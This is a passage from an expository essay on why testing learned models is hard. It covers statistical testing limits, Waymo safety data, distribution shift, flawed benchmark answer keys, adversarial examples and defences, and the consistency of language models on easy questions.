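Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached this conclusion about ordinary software. Their example is stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

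They also considered whether engineers could test for a shorter time and extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one published experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued and the program processed ten inputs a second, it would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They did not think engineers could rely on several separately written versions either, because at such low failure rates no one can test whether the versions fail independently.

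Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But digital flight controls process ten or more inputs a second.

Testing alone can't establish extreme reliability for rule-based programs either, and aviation guidelines rely on the development process instead. Reviewers of a learned model have no readable design to trace, so more of the safety argument has to come from tests.

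The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. And that is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies:

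| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

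The figure in the second row is much higher because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, and deaths are rare. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to detect the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test drives before releasing them.

### What the crash records of driverless cars now support

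When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In an update dated 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 271.3 million miles through June with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

That is almost exactly the 275 million miles in the table, but Waymo's miles were not free of deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and a passing car hit the rider and drove off. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but crash statistics include every death regardless of fault. With one death, the 95% upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. This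 is above the 2013 human rate, so the record still can't show that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

For injuries, there is now plenty of data. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
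|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund, provides an outside check. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample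 was small.

These comparisons involve judgement. Companies have had to report very minor contacts that a human driver would ignore, so the IIHS researchers judged which of 736 reported crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and kept 22%. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's president said the data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

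Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a further objection from critics, who say that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. But emergency braking mainly stops a car from hitting the one in front, and Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The critics have a better case on minor incidents. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of totals can understate unusual failures and traffic jams.

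There is strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. The evidence covers the whole service, including remote staff who advise cars in uncertain situations, so it doesn't measure the error rate of the learned parts. It also pools many versions of the software. Each version is strictly a different system, but Waymo says that splitting up the miles would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Nearly all of these miles were driven after the cars entered service, so they could not have justified the decision to release the cars.

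### When conditions of use differ from the test

Test examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so a model with a low test error may still be inaccurate under distribution shift.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues showed in 2019 that even a small shift in the data can lower accuracy. They built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and labelling them in a similar way. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. The drop was too large to be due to chance, because 10,000 pictures are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about one point.

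Recht's group attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures. When they chose only pictures whose labels many people had agreed on, the drop disappeared. Another suspected cause was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years, but the models that had done best on the old pictures generally also did best on the new ones, which counts against that explanation. The classifiers they tested are now out of date, but a slight change in how people select test pictures can still shift a score by far more than its margin of error.

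Engineers sometimes find a shift before it appears in the statistics. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to Tucson.com, federal data contained no Waymo incident at a freeway construction site in Phoenix. Crash counts alone would have given no reason to stop the service there. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and none of its five areas gets much snow.

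When Ariane 5 flew in conditions its code was not built for, the inquiry could identify the exact number that was too large for its format. When a classifier's accuracy falls on new pictures, however, engineers may not know what about the pictures caused the drop.

### Models with equal scores

Salay and colleagues point out that two training runs can produce very different models. This also matters for testing, because two models can have the same test error but fail on different inputs.

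Suppose 20 of 10,000 test pictures show people in wheelchairs. Model A recognises all 20 and makes 120 mistakes on the other pictures. Model B misses all 20 and makes 100 mistakes on the others. Both have a test error of 1.2%, so an engineer who looks only at that total has no reason to prefer model A. But if the models are used just outside a hospital, where perhaps one picture in 20 shows a wheelchair user, model B will get about 5% of pictures wrong from missing wheelchair users alone, while model A's error rate will stay about the same.

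Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in real systems in 2020. They repeatedly trained image classifiers on the same examples with the same procedure, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The resulting models scored almost the same on ordinary test pictures but differed much more on pictures with added distortions, such as pixelation. Models that detect diabetic eye disease showed similar variation on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers called the problem *underspecification*, because the training data and test score do not determine which of many models an engineer gets.

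Anyone who reads the code can see that the correct leap-year program and the every-fourth-year shortcut will disagree in 2100, even if they have agreed on every test so far. Engineers can't compare two sets of weights this way, so they have to guess which inputs the models might handle differently and test those. In the example above, a separate score for wheelchair users would have immediately revealed model B's problem, but 20 pictures are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Even a model that missed none of the 20 could have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

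### When the answer key is wrong

A test also requires a way to decide whether each output is correct, which engineers call a *test oracle*. For leap years, the oracle is a division. For compilers, Yang and colleagues did without an oracle by comparing the results of several compilers. Crash records are useful partly because a serious car crash is fairly easy to recognize. But for pictures or exam questions, the oracle is usually a person who wrote down an answer and may have been wrong.

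*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that developers widely use to compare language models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of them in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed each question, its answer and its explanation. Several AI models also attempted the questions, and a second group of experts then made the final decision. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 (27%) passed unchanged. The experts revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

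Some of those 1,143 questions had a fault only in the explanation, which does not affect scores, so the number of wrong answers is smaller. The models' results give a better estimate of how many questions had faults that affected scores. On text questions where the experts changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points after the revision, from 14% to 52%. Across all text questions, it rose 10 points, from 33% to 43%. If the other questions contributed nothing to that 10-point rise, then 10/38, or about a quarter, of the text questions had a fault that affected scores. The other models' results give similar figures. Most of the faulty answers were plain mistakes rather than vague or incomplete answers.

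One such question concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share of the draft that is accepted when the two models are identical. The answer key gave "less than 1", because hardware can introduce small rounding differences. But the question was about the theory, in which the share is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly lost the point.

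The size of the gain should be treated with some caution. AI models helped with the checking, which may have favoured corrections that match the answers models tend to give, and the checkers' employer, Alibaba, makes some of the models they tested. The ranking of the seven models with full results did not change, much as rankings changed little with the new ImageNet pictures. A faulty answer key may therefore still be good enough for choosing between models, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use.

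Mistakes in the answer key also limit how low an error rate a test can measure. If one label in 100 is wrong, a perfect detector will appear to have a 1% error rate. Engineers can recheck every picture on which the model and the label disagree, if there are few enough, but this won't find pictures where both are wrong in the same way.

Testing a rule-based program also requires an oracle, a source of correct answers, and a faulty specification such as the Excel date standard gives wrong ones. Once a system is in use, people often have no correct answers to check it against. Felderer and Ramler point out that users enter combinations of inputs that nobody anticipated, and somebody then has to work out the right response to each.

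### Coverage measures and generated tests

Engineers can try to choose tests that reach rare cases instead of waiting for those cases to turn up. With ordinary code, they look for untested parts by measuring *coverage*, such as the share of the program's lines that at least one test has run. For neural networks, researchers introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of units that at least one test activates, and wrote programs that generate new pictures to activate the remaining units.

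The comparison with code coverage is weak. A modest number of pictures might activate each of 1,000 units at least once and still leave almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive units untried. Code coverage has limits too, since two tests can run every line of the faulty leap-year shortcut and still miss the fault. But a line of code usually does something a person can name, which lets a tester judge what a test has covered, while a unit in a network often does not.

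Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by generating sets of pictures with higher and higher neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects. Their pictures also looked less natural and pushed the models towards particular categories. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that engineers have tested a model thoroughly.

Other generated tests don't need an oracle. An engineer can take a street picture, brighten it slightly and check that the detector still finds the same people. Nobody has to label the new picture, because the detector should give the same answer for both versions. Testers call a requirement like this a *metamorphic relation*. Checking it can expose inconsistent answers, but a detector that misses the same person in both pictures still passes.

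Simulation reduces the amount of test driving the most. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once in 100,000 miles of driving. A car would have to drive about 300 million miles to encounter this 3,000 times. A simulator can produce 3,000 cases quickly, and if the car handles all of them, its failure rate in this situation is at most one in 1,000 by the 3/*n* rule. Since the situation arises once in 100,000 miles, it would cause at most one failure per 100 million miles.

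The calculation assumes that the simulated children look and move like real ones, that the estimated frequency is right, and that the engineers repeat the exercise for every other dangerous situation. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the total leaves out any situation that nobody has thought of. Generated tests are excellent at finding faults, but engineers can calculate a failure rate from them only if they know how often each kind of case occurs on real roads. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests for the same reason that they rejected relying on test drives alone, but still expected some uncertainty to remain.

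Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging for the situations that kill people today. But human drivers had caused every crash in the study, so the simulation could not reveal a new kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

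## Must small changes in the input be able to change the output?

A slight change to a picture usually shouldn't change a program's answer, so a test may brighten a street picture and check that the answer stays the same. But no program that answers yes for some pictures and no for others can keep its answer through every slight change. A picture of a pedestrian can be turned into a picture of the same street with nobody in it by changing one colour value of one pixel at a time, by one of its 255 steps. With 150,528 colour values, this takes at most about 38 million changes. A detector that is right about both pictures answers "pedestrian" at the start and "no pedestrian" at the end, so at least one of these invisible changes flips its answer. The same is true of a hand-written program, and of a person who has to answer yes or no every time.

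The output of a rule-based program changes abruptly at thresholds that people wrote. Ariane's number conversion worked for 32,767 and failed for 32,768. An abrupt change is fine if the correct answer changes at the same point, as it does between 1999 and 2000, because only 2000 was a leap year. But a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year also changes its answer between 1899 and 1900, when neither was a leap year. *Sensitivity* is the tendency of the output to change abruptly after a slight change in the input that should not matter.

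A programmer can find the thresholds in ordinary code by reading it. In a learned model, the boundary between two answers depends on millions of weights, and it can lie very close to ordinary pictures without anyone noticing.

### Adversarial examples

Two research groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, showed in 2013 that a small change in the input often changes a model's output. They changed the labels that models gave to pictures by altering the pixels very slightly, often too slightly for a person to see. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows one that a network labels as a traffic light, though the picture is of an ox.

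Finding an adversarial example uses the same calculation as training, which changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes each number in the picture in the direction that raises the loss. One of the earliest and simplest methods, from 2014, changes every number once by the same small amount. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the directions after each one.

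A simple model shows why tiny changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a picture consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A detector multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. The attacker may change each number in the picture by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

If the attacker raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative weight, all the changes push the total the same way. If the directions are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

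$$\underbrace{150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255}}_{\text{aligned changes}} \approx 5.9 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255}}_{\text{random changes}} \approx 0.015$$

Many models use the logistic function to convert such a total into a probability. With this function, the aligned changes, which raise the total from −3 to 2.9, raise the detector's probability that somebody is on the road from about 5% to about 95%. Random changes of the same size have an effect 388 times smaller. An engineer who tests the detector with random noise will correctly conclude that noise of this strength hardly affects it, but will not discover the effect of the aligned changes.

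Real networks are more complex than a simple sum, but most behave like one when the input changes only slightly. As long as the same units stay on, the network's scores are a weighted sum of the pixel values. Nolte and colleagues attribute sensitivity to the nonlinearity that makes learned models powerful. This explanation seems incomplete, because the detector in the example is completely linear, yet a small change can flip its output simply because it has many inputs that each count a little.

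The calculation doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so if a person had written down the same 150,528 weights, the program would be just as easy to fool. But people don't write programs with that many weights by hand. A bank's hand-written credit score might add up ten items, and if they are equally weighted, an aligned change has only about three times the effect of a random one.

### An argument that they are inevitable

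Shafahi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, no model, however good, can avoid adversarial examples altogether. Their proof uses a strange property of spaces with many dimensions, where each number in the input is one dimension.

Consider the Earth's surface, and extend the northern hemisphere southwards by a tenth of the Earth's radius, or about 640 km. The extended region covers 55% of the globe. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same extension of a half covers at least 99.6%. Almost every point on such a sphere is close to the dividing line, and the half is the *hardest* region to extend. Any other region that covers at least half of the sphere grows by at least as much, whatever its shape. This fact gives the proof:

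1. Choose a category to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible inputs. With two or more categories, there always is one.
2. The inputs that get some other label then cover at least half of the space.
3. In many dimensions, nearly every point in the space is therefore within a short distance of an input with another label.
4. An input is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and no input with another label is that close. Safe inputs can fill only a tiny part of the space.
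5. If the real members of the category are spread widely enough, few of them can fall in that tiny part. All the others are either misclassified or have an adversarial example nearby.

The proof covers any function that gives each input a label, including a rule-based program. It also covers a classifier that labels every picture in the category correctly, in which case some pictures really would be a tiny step from a different category.

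Images don't lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues proved a second version for the cube of all possible images, in which each value runs from 0 to 1. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the result. With *ε* as the straight-line distance that an attacker may move the picture, the probability that a random picture from the category is misclassified or has an adversarial example within that distance is at least

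$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here *U* is the greatest density of the category's pictures anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread over all possible images.

The strength of the guarantee depends on *U*. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 moves a picture a distance of about 1.52. If the category's pictures were spread evenly over the cube, *U* would be 1, and the formula would guarantee that at least 99.99% of them were vulnerable at that distance. If the pictures instead used only half of the range of each value, they would fill 1/2<sup>150,528</sup> of the cube, and *U* would be about 10<sup>45,313</sup>. The formula would then guarantee nothing until *ε* reached about 182, which is equivalent to changing every value by nearly half of its full range. A change that large would wreck the picture, so the result would not count as an adversarial example.

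### Do real pictures meet the conditions?

Photographs are packed much more tightly than that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this difficulty and gave an example of an image class whose robustness has no fundamental link to the number of dimensions. They argued that vulnerability is caused mainly by how the data are distributed.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, used real data to check a related theorem about models that already make some errors. Suppose a model is wrong about 1% of pictures. If those errors are scattered among the other pictures, almost every picture may be a small change away from an error, but hardly any other picture is if the errors lie together, far from the rest. The most isolated region that still contains 1% of the pictures sets the theoretical limit on robustness.

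Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a method for finding such regions from samples, and proved that its estimate approaches the true limit as the number of samples and the complexity of the regions grow together. They applied it to standard sets of small images, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals in ten categories). In most settings, the best models of the time made far more errors under attack than the limit required, so geometry could not be the only reason they were vulnerable. However, the method shows only that a sufficiently isolated error region exists. Training a model whose errors all fall inside that region may be much harder or even infeasible.

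In 2023 Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category is *localized*, meaning that nearly all of its pictures fit into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The half-range example meets this condition, because each additional value halves the volume. Localization alone isn't enough, since two localized categories could still lie right next to each other. Pal and colleagues also proved that a robust classifier does exist if the categories are far enough apart as well.

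Real images seem to meet the first condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled high-resolution images down to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of input values but kept the content the same. The volume that each category occupied shrank exponentially as the resolution rose, contrary to what the inevitability theorems assume.

Large images were easier to attack than small ones, so that cannot be the whole explanation. In every comparison across different kinds of network, including some with defences, the distortion an attacker needed for a given success rate fell as the resolution rose. An attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer needed only slightly more distortion than one who would accept any wrong answer, and this difference also shrank at higher resolutions.

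The simple detector behaves similarly. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, 49 times fewer than the larger picture. If the detector's weights are seven times as large, so that random changes have the same effect as before, aligned changes of 1/255 move the total by only 0.84, a seventh of 5.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect in real networks comes from the networks' design or from the way geometry and data interact. Nobody has proved that a pedestrian detector has to be this sensitive. The theorems that would prove it rest on an assumption that photographs appear to violate, and experiments have shown the sensitivity only in the models that training produces.

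### What defences achieve

Most of the early defences failed quickly. Shafahi and colleagues list methods that compressed pictures before classifying them, added random steps or cleaned pictures up with a second model. They describe how two papers, from 2017 and 2018, broke a series of these methods. The defence that has lasted best is *adversarial training*. For each training picture, it first looks for the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture.

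It has a cost in ordinary accuracy, and a constructed example in the style of a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues shows one possible reason. Suppose a detector can use two sources of information:

- One strong clue is right 95% of the time, and no small change can alter it.
- There are also 10,000 faint clues. Each averages +0.03 when a pedestrian is present and −0.03 when nobody is there, with random variation of about 1 either way.

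A single faint clue is of little use on its own. But the average of all 10,000 varies by only 0.01, so its sign gives the right answer 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore produce a model that relies on the faint clues. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06, which is tiny compared with their normal variation, moves the average from +0.03 to −0.03 and makes the model wrong 99.87% of the time. A model that uses only the strong clue stays 95% accurate under attack, but it is nearly five points less accurate than the other model on ordinary pictures, and more training data wouldn't close that gap.

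Nobody knows how closely photographs resemble this example. People recognise pedestrians very accurately and don't seem to need the faint clues, which suggests that the strong clues in a photograph are good enough and that models haven't yet learned them properly.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by defending models against attack. It covered 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with the same combination of four attacks. The table compares the average for the defended models in each group with the best undefended model. In three of the groups, the attacker may change each value in the picture by up to the stated amount. In the fourth, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the original picture and the changed one.

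| Pictures | Attacker's limit | Defended models | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best undefended model on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

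The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit correctly classifies 93.6% of the 10,000 test pictures without an attack and 75.28% under attack. The best undefended model correctly classifies 99.5% without an attack, but undefended models typically get almost everything wrong under an attack of this strength.

Comparing every defended model with the best undefended one exaggerates how much accuracy the defence loses, because the best undefended models often have a better design too. When Bunzel compared models of exactly the same design, the average loss on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit was 7.9 points instead of 12.0. Across all four groups, a defended model beat its undefended counterpart in only two cases, each time by less than half a point, and in one or both of those cases the designs may have been similar rather than identical.

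The leaderboard entries run only to 2024, so newer defences may do better. But the scores under attack are upper limits. They count the pictures on which four particular attacks failed, and only a proof can rule out that a stronger attack would succeed on a given picture.

Small changes calculated to alter the output matter more when a system has an attacker, who can choose how to change each pixel. For a pedestrian detector on an ordinary street, the more relevant changes are ones nobody designed, such as rain, sensor noise, a different camera or a person carrying an umbrella. Language models constantly face such undesigned changes because users phrase the same question differently.

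### Easy questions asked sixteen times

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of how dependably language models solve easy problems, whereas most tests measure how hard a problem a model can solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes the test's 544 short prompts, which are grouped into 136 families of four. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

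The researchers started from failures shared on social media after the release of new models. They sorted 500 trial prompts by the skill each one needed and identified 23 skills, 20 of which appear in the final test. They then wrote new questions that each tested a single skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a failure on it had to look absurd for a model that can do advanced mathematics. At least one of five models from spring 2026 also had to have answered it wrong at least once in four attempts.

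Each family consists of one such question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. At least three out of four human raters answered each original question correctly. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 79 of the families combine text with images and 57 use text alone. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

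Under the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. Under the lenient measure, one success is enough. The researchers tested 18 models, without web search or the ability to run code.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and passing 100% of families under the lenient measure and 92.4% under the strict one. The five leading models all reached 100% on the lenient measure but averaged 85.8% on the strict one, with Gemini 4 Carbon fifth at 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Nearly all of these models can solve nearly all of the families, so they differ in how often they fail on something they are able to do.

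About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects another 23%. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text and symbols. An ordinary program could answer the neon-sign question correctly every time if someone first typed in the letters and their colours. Unlike picking the third letter of each word, reading the sign from a photograph has no complete specification.

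Although the questions were easy, the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%. The error rates are also higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly.

### Why the failures cluster

Estimating an error rate from the strict score requires assuming something like independence between attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, a model would pass a family with probability *p*<sup>16</sup>. A model that made one error in 200 attempts would then score 0.995<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.923, which is almost exactly GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

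But GPT-6.2 Astra was right on only 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It passed many more because its errors fell mostly in the same few families.

Sixteen attempts at each of the 136 families give 2,176 answers, of which about 48 are wrong at 97.8% accuracy. If those errors were scattered at random, about 41 families would have at least one. The strict score implies that only about 10 do, with an average of between four and five errors each. The model is wrong nearly 30% of the time on those families and almost never on the rest. At 99.5% accuracy, there would be only 11 errors in all.

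Kim, Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics problems built from templates with varying numbers and other details. Three capable models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed systematically on certain versions of a problem instead of at random. This pattern can reduce the number of attempts needed for testing. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing that a model is right 99.999% of the time takes about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates with up to 156 times fewer attempts than uniform sampling needs by concentrating on the versions most likely to fail.

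Clustering also weakens some common remedies, such as asking a model three times and taking the majority answer. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, this would cut its error rate from 2.2% to about 0.14%. With the errors concentrated in 10 families, and equally likely on every attempt within them, it would cut the rate only to about 1.5%.

An agent's chance of completing a long task depends on whether the steps resemble each other. An agent that repeats one kind of step hundreds of times may do it almost perfectly or fail constantly, depending on whether the model handles that kind of step badly. If the steps all differ, the clustering of errors doesn't make the whole task more likely to succeed. A chain of 32 unrelated steps, each with a 97.8% chance of success, fails more than half the time.

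### Rewording a question and asking it twice

The families in *Humanity's First Exam* mix new wording with new objects and layouts, so their scores don't show how much wording matters by itself. In an earlier study, from 2024, Cao and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by giving models each request in several phrasings with the same meaning. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, scored 45 percentage points higher with the best phrasing of each request than with the worst.

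Mirzadeh and colleagues, also in 2024, changed details in school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. This doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Those models are long out of date, and the current leaders do far better on such problems, but their strict scores on *Humanity's First Exam* show that they are still not completely consistent.

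Rule-based programs mostly avoid the problem by accepting very few phrasings. A leap-year program that expects four digits will reject "nineteen hundred" with an error message. This is a kind of abstention, and it leaves the user to rephrase the input. Programs that try to interpret free text with hand-written rules can't avoid the problem this way. If a rule looks for the word "refund", a customer who writes "I want my money back" gets the wrong response.

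Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because chatbots pick each word by a random draw. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, it will be wrong about one time in ten. Developers can switch the draw off, so that the model always picks the most likely word. It will then answer that question correctly every time. But on a question where a wrong answer has a probability of 60%, it will be wrong every time instead of 60% of the time. Consistent answers are easier to test, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

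Even when a language model doesn't pick its words at random, its answers to the same input can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

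Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in 2025. It asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 *tokens*, the chunks of text a model writes in. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City, which is also correct. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of operations no longer depended on the other requests, all 1,000 responses were the same, although the model ran more slowly. The cause was ordinary rounding, and a rule-based program that adds decimals in a varying order can have the same problem.

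It is less clear how fast consistency is improving. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) applied twelve measures of reliability to 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved modestly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the new test in the six months to November. Some of that progress was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen questions that models from the start of that period got wrong.

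## Does it matter that nobody can read how a model decides?

Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's wrong answers to easy questions fall into about ten families, but an engineer can't find out why by looking inside the model for a faulty step. People with access to the model can inspect its weights, but they can't tell from them why it gives a particular answer. This is called *opacity*. People who object to it often conflate the claim that it causes errors with the claim that it stops people from finding, predicting and repairing them. Only the second claim holds directly.

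A system's true error depends only on which output it gives for each input, whether or not anyone understands the steps in between. An unlabeled table of 400 ones and zeros could replace the leap-year program and still be right about every year, though a reader could hardly tell what the table was for. The shortcut that treats every fourth year as a leap year is very easy to read, but it is wrong about 1900.

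Opacity raises error rates indirectly, because errors that people can't find stay in the system. However, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* lists opacity as one of four deficiencies in models, and traces at most five of the 20 problems it found with the SQuaRE quality standard to opacity.

### Repairing a rule and repairing a model

When someone reports that a program treats 1900 as a leap year, a programmer finds the missing century rule, adds it and reruns the tests. The new rule applies only to years divisible by 100, so the programmer knows beforehand that it cannot change the answers for the other 396 years in every 400.

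A pedestrian detector that misses people in dark coats takes more work:

1. The engineers collect the missed pictures and guess what they have in common. It might be the coats, the low light or the wet road.
2. They gather and label more pictures of that kind.
3. They retrain the model, which can change any of its weights.
4. They rerun every test, because the effects may reach far beyond dark coats.

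Suppose the detector made 120 errors on 10,000 test pictures before retraining and makes 95 afterwards. Retraining may have fixed 40 of the old errors and introduced 15 new ones. In 2021, Sijie Yan and colleagues called these new errors "negative flips" and found them even when the newer model was more accurate overall.

Seeing part of how a model decides can shorten this process. Some tools colour the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. If the colour falls on the road behind a missed pedestrian, the engineers have a better idea of which pictures to collect. If it falls where a person would look, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* suggests checking the label, since the mistake may be there.

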